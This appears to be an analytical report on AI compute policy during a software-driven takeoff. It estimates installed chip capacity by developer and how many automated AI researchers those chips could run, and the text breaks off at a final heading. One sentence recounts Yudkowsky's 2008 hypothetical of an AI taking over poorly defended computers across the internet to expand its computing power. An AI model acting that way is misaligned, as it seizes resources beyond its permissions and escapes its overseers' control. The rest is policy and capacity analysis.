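# Installed AI chips or new chip supply: which matters in a software-driven takeoff

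## The argument and what is needed to follow it

AI chips are processors that specialise in the parallel arithmetic behind modern AI systems. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading ones, and governments treat them as strategic goods. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also control the machines and components used to make them. These measures affect chips not yet made or delivered, but do little about the millions already running in data centres.

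That could become a serious gap if AI systems took over the work of AI research. In a software-driven takeoff, they would improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerated rapidly with little or no added hardware. If one began this month, would it matter more who gets next year's chips or how people use today's?

### What AI chips do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, whether it owns its chips or rents them. It needs chips for training, experiments and inference. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Experiments are smaller runs that test a research idea, such as a change to the training method, before the developer uses it in a large run. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

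An AI system would also use inference to do research. An automated researcher is one running copy of an AI system doing the work of a human AI researcher. A developer with twice the inference compute (the computing capacity for running models) can run about twice as many copies of the same model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, liken this to expanding a pool of researchers. Those researchers would still need experiment compute, the computing capacity for testing their ideas.

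Most AI chips can switch between these jobs, so a developer that wanted more automated researchers could take chips away from its customers. It would lose revenue, because few of the chips sit idle. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

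### Stock and flow

The installed base is the stock of AI chips that are powered and working in data centres at a given moment. New supply is the flow of chips into that stock, which have yet to leave the factory, reach a data centre and start work. Sales figures don't measure either one exactly, because they include chips that have shipped but are not yet working. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, but a chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load and can't run until its site has the electricity.

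A count of chips is a poor measure of either quantity, because one chip may do several times the work of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, and puts the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Chip counts can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were more powerful.

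H100e can also measure the chip capacity a developer uses rather than owns, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies it that way to research, training and inference together. But H100e reflects only peak arithmetic, and a running model is also limited by memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Automated researchers would be agents of this sort, so a count in H100e probably understates how fast the capacity to run them has grown.

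New supply is large relative to the stock of chips already sold. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. If growth continues at that rate, three months of new supply will add about a quarter to the stock's capacity, and nine months will double it.

If every chip factory stopped tomorrow, the installed base would nevertheless grow for a while, as chips in transit reached their data centres, and then shrink slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates gives an AI chip a likely working life of three to six years, and at the present rate of growth more than four-fifths of all capacity is under two years old. The world would lose the next doubling of capacity, and how much that matters depends on how long a takeoff lasts.

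### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own development in several ways, some of which depend more on new chips than others. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In each, AI improves something that makes AI better, and the better AI then improves it further. The table gives their rough odds that each loop, once AI runs all of it, could by itself make progress accelerate, so that each advance takes less time than the one before. The estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

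| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, synthetic data, better ways to use a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model; much less for changes after training | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips, through the research that Nvidia, TSMC and their suppliers do | Many months to produce a large stock of the new chips | About 65% |
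| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Only the software loop can run without new hardware. In the other two loops, a better chip design or a faster factory doesn't improve AI until someone makes and installs the chips. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's revenue that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A limit on chip production would therefore directly constrain both hardware loops but leave the software loop with the chips it already had.

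They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. If software progress later stalled, a takeoff could continue through better chips and then more chips, and new chip supply would matter again.

### The argument in four steps

The case for looking at installed chips first, and at new supply second, goes like this:

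1. The takeoff runs on software. AI systems improve AI software, and each improvement helps to produce the next.
2. The chips already in data centres are enough to start this process and to sustain it.
3. The process is over, or far advanced, before a restriction on new chips reduces the capacity at work.
4. So the lever that matters is control over how people use installed chips.

Diminishing returns could defeat the claim about software. If each round of ideas is harder to find than the last, and AI adds research effort too slowly to compensate, automation speeds up progress only temporarily. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a short version of his paper, cites the rapidly falling returns to spending on drug and agricultural research, and adds that even a mild decline compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. Davidson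 and colleagues give the software loop a 50% chance, so by their own estimate the argument is about as likely as not to fail at its first step.

The claim that deployed chips suffice would be false if automated researchers ran short of compute for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* ranks this as the best objection to a takeoff driven by software alone, but says there is a good chance that compute would become a bottleneck only late in the takeoff.

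Timing here means the length of the takeoff compared with the supply lag, which is the time between a restriction on making or shipping chips and the first drop in working capacity below what it would have been without the restriction. A takeoff of a few months could be shorter than the lag, but one of three years would almost certainly be longer. By the end of those three years, a world with normal chip supply would have many times the capacity of a world without it.

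The argument also depends on when a restriction begins. It works only against restrictions that start late, because new supply becomes part of the installed base. A chip that never reached a buyer in 2024 is missing from that buyer's data centre now, so a restriction that began years before a takeoff has already changed the stock of chips the takeoff runs on.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion also requires that someone can control the use of installed chips quickly enough. If a government cannot tell what a data centre is running, or needs a year to act on what it learns, controlling installed chips is no more effective than restricting new supply, which comes too late.

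### Where the idea comes from

The worry that a takeoff could run on existing machines predates current AI. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that computing hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's theory of how to make it think, so getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump. He called this gap a hardware overhang. He also imagined an AI that improves itself too slowly to matter on a thousand processors, then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more. He thought that even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve itself only ten times faster, that might be enough to start a runaway process.

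A conference paper turned the overhang into an argument about timing. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a forecast then common among AI researchers: hardware to match the human brain would become cheap within several decades, the software would follow within two more, and human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. They asked what happens if the second step is the slow one. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, sets out their reasoning:

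- If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI appears on about the largest machine that anyone can afford. Little capacity is left over for more copies, and growth from then on has to wait for new hardware.
- If software is the last obstacle, hardware has gone on improving in the meantime. When the software finally works, there is room to run many copies at once, or faster ones, and the takeoff can be sharp.

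New supply sets the pace if hardware is the constraint, and the installed base does if software is. Sandberg leaned towards software, arguing that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had brought no comparable gain in machine intelligence. He raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips, so that less hardware would be waiting when the software breakthrough came, though he doubted that anyone would want this. Slowing the trend would restrict supply, but it would work by starting decades before the breakthrough.

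AI's development since then fits neither case neatly. Developers built large language models by spending as much on hardware as they could afford, which looks like the first case, where no overhang should exist. But training such a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), estimates that the hardware that trains a model with human-level general ability could run millions of copies at once. If that is even roughly right, a developer at the limit of its training budget still has an enormous surplus of hardware for inference. Shulman and Sandberg's argument assumed that the first such AI would cost about as much to build as to run. Without that assumption, an early takeoff could be sharp too.

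The word "overhang" is used in more than one sense. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), it means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does, and that owners can divert the hardware to that purpose. Others use it to mean that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. *Taboo compute overhang* favours this second definition but says that hardly anyone agrees on one. The AI Impacts sense is the relevant one for the argument about installed chips. Today's chips are already in use, so diverting them would require somebody to give up that use.

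In 2025, David Manheim, a policy researcher, applied similar reasoning to chip policy. He argued that if takeoff is fast, where the chips will be is already settled, because policies on chip factories and power plants take effect over the next decade and not before 2028. In a slow takeoff, where AI adds perhaps 1 to 5% to yearly economic growth by 2030, he expected the technology to spread everywhere long before any country could turn its chip production into a decisive lead. On this view, who makes the chips matters little in either case.

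Manheim's evidence concerns factories and power, the slowest parts of the supply chain. Rules about who may buy finished chips work faster, and after replies raised this point, he accepted that export controls would probably matter. He did not recommend controlling how chips are used, either. He thought that in the fastest scenarios it was arguably too late for even that to decide the outcome, and only the short leads of particular companies would still matter.

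That last doubt seems hasty. The location of the chips determines whose laws apply to them, and Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A limit on the use of installed chips would therefore be primarily an American decision.

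## Counting the chips already in use

No public register lists the AI chips in use in data centres worldwide, so researchers estimate how many there are. They add up the chips sold, subtract those not yet running, and break down the rest by owner and then by user. Epoch AI has done this for the end of 2025, and most of the figures below are its estimates.

### Chips sold and chips running

For most chip designers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips sold from the revenue that companies such as Nvidia report and the estimated price of each chip model. It then compares the result with the shipment totals Nvidia sometimes releases. Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

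There is much less evidence on Amazon, because it mostly rents out its Trainium chips and so has no chip sales to report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites in January 2026 and assumes these are about half of all those deployed. The total would then be 2.6 million, but Amazon has disclosed only 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds the capacity of an H100, so the gap is about 0.8 million H100e, or about 4% of the world total.

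Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, replacing the 15 million the group published in January. The number of physical chips sold happens to be about the same, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Many of those chips were not yet running. A chip company records a sale when it hands the hardware to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and be installed. Epoch AI allows for this delay by using sales totals from an earlier date. If the delay is one quarter, the capacity running at the end of December is what companies had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

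Nobody has good data on the delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" by the end of that year, but those figures leave out the time for assembling servers. Problems can also cause delays across the industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 servers for months after cloud companies had received them.

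Epoch AI points out that an average delay can also mislead. Suppose a third of all chips start work immediately and the others wait a year. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 7 million of the 20 million H100e were already a year old. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 7 million running, but the true number would be 11 million. This effect and CoreWeave's faster installation both support the higher estimate of 16 million, which Epoch AI uses as its reference case.

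### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

A list of chip owners is a poor guide to who trains the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, barely appear. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of hyperscalers and get a share of their parents' chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is unusual because its parent, SpaceX, owns most of the chips it uses.

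Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. They cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A share of Google's chips |
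| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own data centres |

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by running each estimate many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and reporting the middle 90% of the results. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has stated how many chips its main sites hold. Epoch AI's methodology gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median, 635,000, and includes a one-in-three chance that part of another large cluster was already running on 31 December.

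The main uncertainty for Google is how it divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI computing served the cloud business in 2025. That half includes the capacity that runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, so part of it still counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which averages out at 46%, or 1.58 million H100e.

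Meta has no cloud business, but it runs large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that these recommender systems use roughly half of Meta's 1.7 million running H100e, but calls the split "pretty rough".

Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. There is also some physical evidence for a total above a million H100e. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips by December, and it probably gave Anthropic another site in Mississippi with around 200,000. Anthropic also rents other chips from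 Amazon and Google.

### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over time, which it gave in gigawatts of electrical power: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting the 2025 figure into H100e requires a few assumptions, which Epoch AI sets out. A simplified version of its calculation follows.

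1. Take 1.9 gigawatts as IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other building loads. That is 1,900 million watts.
2. Find the power each chip needs. OpenAI mostly used two generations of Nvidia chips. A Hopper chip (an H100 or H200) needs 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and a Blackwell chip in a GB200 server needs 1,833. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, which brings the figures to 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
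3. Assume a mix. OpenAI doesn't say which chips it rents, so Epoch AI supposes that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. The result is 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell, or roughly 60% Hopper and 40% Blackwell. The average chip in this mix draws about 1,710 watts.
4. Divide 1,900 million by 1,710. This gives 1.11 million chips, of which 663,000 are Hopper and 448,000 Blackwell.
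5. Weight them by capacity. A Hopper chip counts as 1 H100e and a Blackwell as 2.53, so the total is 663,000 + (448,000 × 2.53), or about 1.80 million H100e.

Epoch AI's published median of 1.74 million is 3% lower. Its full model includes some older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt, and uses ranges for most inputs.

Power alone is a poor measure of computing capacity because capacity also depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would amount to 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were Hopper, and 2.3 million if all were Blackwell. Neither extreme is realistic, since OpenAI already had 0.6 gigawatts before Blackwell chips arrived in quantity. Its power grew about threefold in 2025, while its capacity in H100e grew more than fourfold.

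The other weak point is that by "1.9 gigawatts" OpenAI may have meant the power of whole facilities, in which case less of it reaches the chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a planned campus in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing power. At that ratio, OpenAI's holdings would be about 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, partly because the industry more often quotes IT power.

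OpenAI's spending provides a check that shares almost none of the same inputs. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI divides its own estimate of that rate by rental prices at the time and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year for 1.64 million H100e, OpenAI would have paid about $1.70 per H100e per hour. That is plausible, since the research firm SemiAnalysis found three-year rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 in its August 2025 surveys.

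The agreement is reassuring but may be partly luck. For the end of 2024, the same two methods give 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, a gap of about 30%. An error that large in the 2025 figure would not change any conclusion about whether OpenAI could run a very large number of automated researchers.

### The capacity that frontier developers don't use

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI alone has 11%. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were running worldwide, and fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running too. That lowers the estimates to about 1.3 million for DeepMind and 0.8 million for Meta's lab, so the five labs' combined share is 47%. Adjusting only the worldwide total would give 51%.

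Neither version includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e. Adding that many would raise the two-quarter share to around half. But OpenAI has no operational control over these chips, so it couldn't switch them to research. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

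So the five developers used less than half of the world's capacity if installation is quick, and about half if it is slow. Recommender systems at Google and Meta use a large part of the rest. Epoch AI also lists smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Chinese companies own some of this remaining capacity as well.

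A frontier developer that wanted more automated researchers during a takeoff could try to rent chips from these other users instead of waiting for new ones to be made. Anthropic did something similar in May 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, whose chips SpaceXAI had been using until then. The contract covered about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic was using five months earlier.

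It is harder to say how much of the reserve a developer could get quickly. Cloud contracts often run for five years, and Google and Meta earn a lot from their recommender systems. Hourly rental prices for chips had already risen about 30% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were the main cause. A sudden attempt to rent several million more chips would presumably raise prices much further.

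The reserve is also shrinking as a share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of running capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips.

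### How a count goes wrong

Rented chips are easy to count twice. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres, and Anthropic was using at least 280,000 of them. Adding SpaceX's fleet to Anthropic's holdings would count those chips twice. Rentals can also form chains, as when Google agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX from October 2026 while renting out its own chips to Anthropic. One way to avoid double counting is to count chips only where they physically run. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does this for Nvidia chips, listing them under each cluster's owner or operator rather than its tenants. It also separates deployed chips from those still being installed and those only announced.

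Counting sold chips as running causes a bigger error when sales are growing fast. Google owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that 31% of them were not yet running. The same delay would cause little error if the stock had grown slowly.

Counting in H100e also leaves out differences in memory. When a model writes text, it produces one word or fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the chip is handling few requests at once, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, and faster arithmetic doesn't help. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but its memory is larger and about 40% faster. In SemiAnalysis's August 2025 surveys, renters paid $1.60 an hour for the H200 and $1.30 for the H100, or 23% more for the chip with better memory.

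Epoch AI counts capacity as "used" if it is available to the developer, and it doesn't estimate how much of that capacity is idle at any moment.

### Holdings in late 2026

Epoch AI has not published full estimates for 2026, so the current count has to come from partial evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing this year, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of December. That is at least 5.5 million H100e if all the added chips are at least as efficient as the Blackwell chips in the conversion above. If capacity instead grows roughly fourfold, as Epoch AI expects, the total would be 7 million.

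Anthropic's finances are now public because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares on an American exchange. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the prospectus as showing that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion from a later version of the prospectus. That is more than Anthropic's reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of computing spending in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

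Estimating the number of chips from this spending is much less reliable than it was for OpenAI in 2025. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. As a rough guide to how much more, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or around $4.50 an hour for each, three times the going rate in August 2025.

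If Anthropic paid a similar price for its short-term capacity and $1.50 for the rest, it was using about 2 million H100e on average during the third quarter. If it paid $1.50 for everything, the average was about 3 million. Both estimates are rough because the expense includes more than chips, but known additions support at least the lower one. Anthropic had more than a million Trainium2 chips in use by April 2026, and Colossus 1 added more capacity.

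Forecasts for the end of the year are higher. Measured AI, a newsletter on data-centre construction that Parekh quotes, projects 5 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026. With the same mix of chips as in 2025, that would be about 4.3 million H100e, at least 40% more than the third-quarter average. An increase of that size is possible, because Anthropic's computing expense rose 77% between the second and third quarters, though some of that rise came from higher prices.

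Anthropic may lose some of its new capacity. Its agreements with SpaceX run to 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. If SpaceX took the chips back, the world's installed base would stay the same size, but SpaceXAI would have several hundred thousand more H100e for its own use.

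For now, SpaceXAI has fewer chips than its parent's building programme suggests. It had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 after Colossus 1 went to Anthropic, possibly less because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. The deal with Google removes another 280,000 or so. SpaceX is still building, and Epoch AI forecasts 1.8 million H100e at Colossus 2 by early 2027, before subtracting what SpaceX rents out.

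### Contracted capacity

Newly announced deals are for much more capacity than these figures, but most of it doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts, of which Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Anthropic also has a contract with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU chips that start arriving in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Parekh puts the company's total commitments at about 15 gigawatts, three times what Measured AI projects for 2026.

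The dollar totals are even harder to interpret. Forlini adds up $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments, while Cape Fear Advisors reports $895 billion from the amended prospectus. The totals differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts over the summer and autumn. The filing's categories also overlap. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, finds $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, and warns against adding them together.

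Some of this capacity may never arrive. About $214 billion of the $895 billion is either conditional, for example on a supplier raising the money or getting permission to build, or under contracts that can still be canceled. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $214 billion after September 2027.

Even after a buyer signs a firm contract, the chips take time to start running. Meta agreed in September 2025 to buy $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 that Meta was then paying at most $0.8 billion a year, so no more than about a third of the capacity was in use six months after the deal.

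OpenAI's recent contracts are mostly at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November it signed a six-year deal with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD chips (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Oracle will own the chips at a New Mexico site that is still under construction, and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e there in the last quarter of 2028, almost three times what OpenAI used in all its data centres at the end of 2025.

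## How many automated researchers those chips could run

The same set of chips could run a few thousand automated researchers or a few million. The number depends on how much of its capacity a developer gives to research, how large the model is, how much text each copy has to keep in view and how fast each copy has to work. Once the developer has made those choices, the rest is division:

copies = (H100e held × share given to research × tokens per second from each H100e) ÷ tokens per second for each copy

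Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The most certain number in the formula is OpenAI's holdings at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e. The token output of each H100e is much harder to estimate, because it can vary 40-fold on the same chips running the same model.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the input, which might be a question, a file of code or the record of everything an agent has done so far. It then writes its output one token at a time, which is called decoding.

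Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because the model can process thousands of input tokens together and the chips load its parameters from memory only once for all of them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, limits decoding, because the chips have to reload the parameters for every new token. They also have to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text each time.

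Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With ideal hardware, the calculation goes like this:

1. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, or 0.87 seconds.
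2. One pass can produce a token for every user at once, so those 0.87 seconds are the same for one user or for several hundred. Each user adds only about 0.5 milliseconds, for reading that user's KV cache.
3. Each user also adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, most of it for the input.
4. The rack can do arithmetic for some users while it reads memory for others, so the total time is whichever of the two takes longer. With few users, memory takes longer. At about 870 users the two are equal, and after that the rack produces no more tokens per second however many users it takes on.

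An operator therefore gets the most out of a rack by running hundreds of copies of a model on it at once. That suits automated researchers, which could all be copies of the same model.

Long inputs reduce the benefit. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 130 users. The model has more text to process, and it also relates each token to every earlier one, so that part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. The longer KV cache also slows decoding.

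Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. That lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The estimate already includes a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

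Epoch AI then scaled this up to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Together they equal roughly 8 million H100e, about 40% of the world's supply. Dividing Epoch AI's totals by 8 million gives the output of one H100e. The last column assumes that each copy generates 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept.

| Input per request (tokens) | Output of all 3.4 million chips (tokens per second) | Output per H100e (tokens per second) | Copies per H100e |
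|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,500 | 71 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 750 | 21 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 63 | 1.8 |

The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest but cuts output by a factor of 40. An average request from a coding agent has around 25,000 input tokens, though sessions can grow to several hundred thousand. An agent that spends days on a research problem would probably be closer to the bottom row unless it regularly cleared out its records.

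### The calculation for OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI used 6% of its chips to run automated researchers, the share that *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects for a leading AI company in 2027. The forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

Six per cent of 1.74 million H100e is about 104,000 H100e. Running Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs, each would produce 750 tokens a second, for a total of 78 million. That is enough for 2.2 million copies at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000-token inputs, the chips would produce only 6.5 million tokens a second, enough for about 190,000 copies.

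Kimi is probably too small a model for this job. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it is close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and well behind GPT-5.5 from April 2026. GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. If half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, and Moonshot charges roughly what Kimi costs to run, then GPT-5.5 is almost four times as expensive to run. A model that could replace a researcher may well be even larger, so the calculation is worth repeating for one ten times the size of Kimi. As a rule of thumb, that divides the number of copies by ten.

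| Model and share of OpenAI's chips | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 6% | 7.5 million | 2.2 million | 190,000 |
| Ten times larger, 6% | 750,000 | 220,000 | 19,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 50% | 62 million | 19 million | 1.6 million |
| Ten times larger, 50% | 6.2 million | 1.9 million | 160,000 |

Some of the simplifications make these numbers too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so a copy with a 128,000-token record reprocesses all of it for each 1,000 tokens it writes. A real agent can keep most of its KV cache from one step to the next. The chips can also serve other copies while an agent waits for programs to finish.

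Other simplifications make the table's figures too high. About 60% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were older Hopper models, and the table assumes that they perform as well per H100e as the newer chips in Epoch AI's calculation. It also assumes that the racks are fully used around the clock.

OpenAI has more chips now. If it ends 2026 with 5.5 to 7 million H100e, as the forecasts in the previous section imply, 6% of that would be 330,000 to 420,000. That is enough to run 700,000 to 900,000 copies of the larger model with 25,000-token inputs, or 59,000 to 75,000 with 128,000-token inputs.

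### How a developer divides its chips

Developers choose what share of their computing capacity goes to research, and they publish little about how they decide. Dean estimated how a leading company would divide its capacity, using OpenAI as the example, but calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

| Use | 2025 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
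| Research experiments | 5% | 14% | 35% |
| Running automated researchers | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean's estimate of 28% for serving customers in 2026 has some support from Anthropic's prospectus, which put serving customers at less than a third of computing spending in the first half of that year. His total, an average of 4 million H100e used by the leading company during 2026, is also plausible for a company that started the year with 1.74 million and may end it with three or four times as many.

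Running the researchers takes only 6% in Dean's scenario, even though they do nearly all the research, because he thinks more copies would produce more ideas than the company could test. Extra chips would therefore be more useful for experiments. Experiments may not limit research that much, but if he is right, a developer could run far more automated researchers than it could use.

A 50% share is close to an upper limit. Under the 2025 split, a company that moved all its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers would reach only 33%. To reach 50%, it would also have to cut training or data generation, which it needs to turn research results into a better model.

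### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

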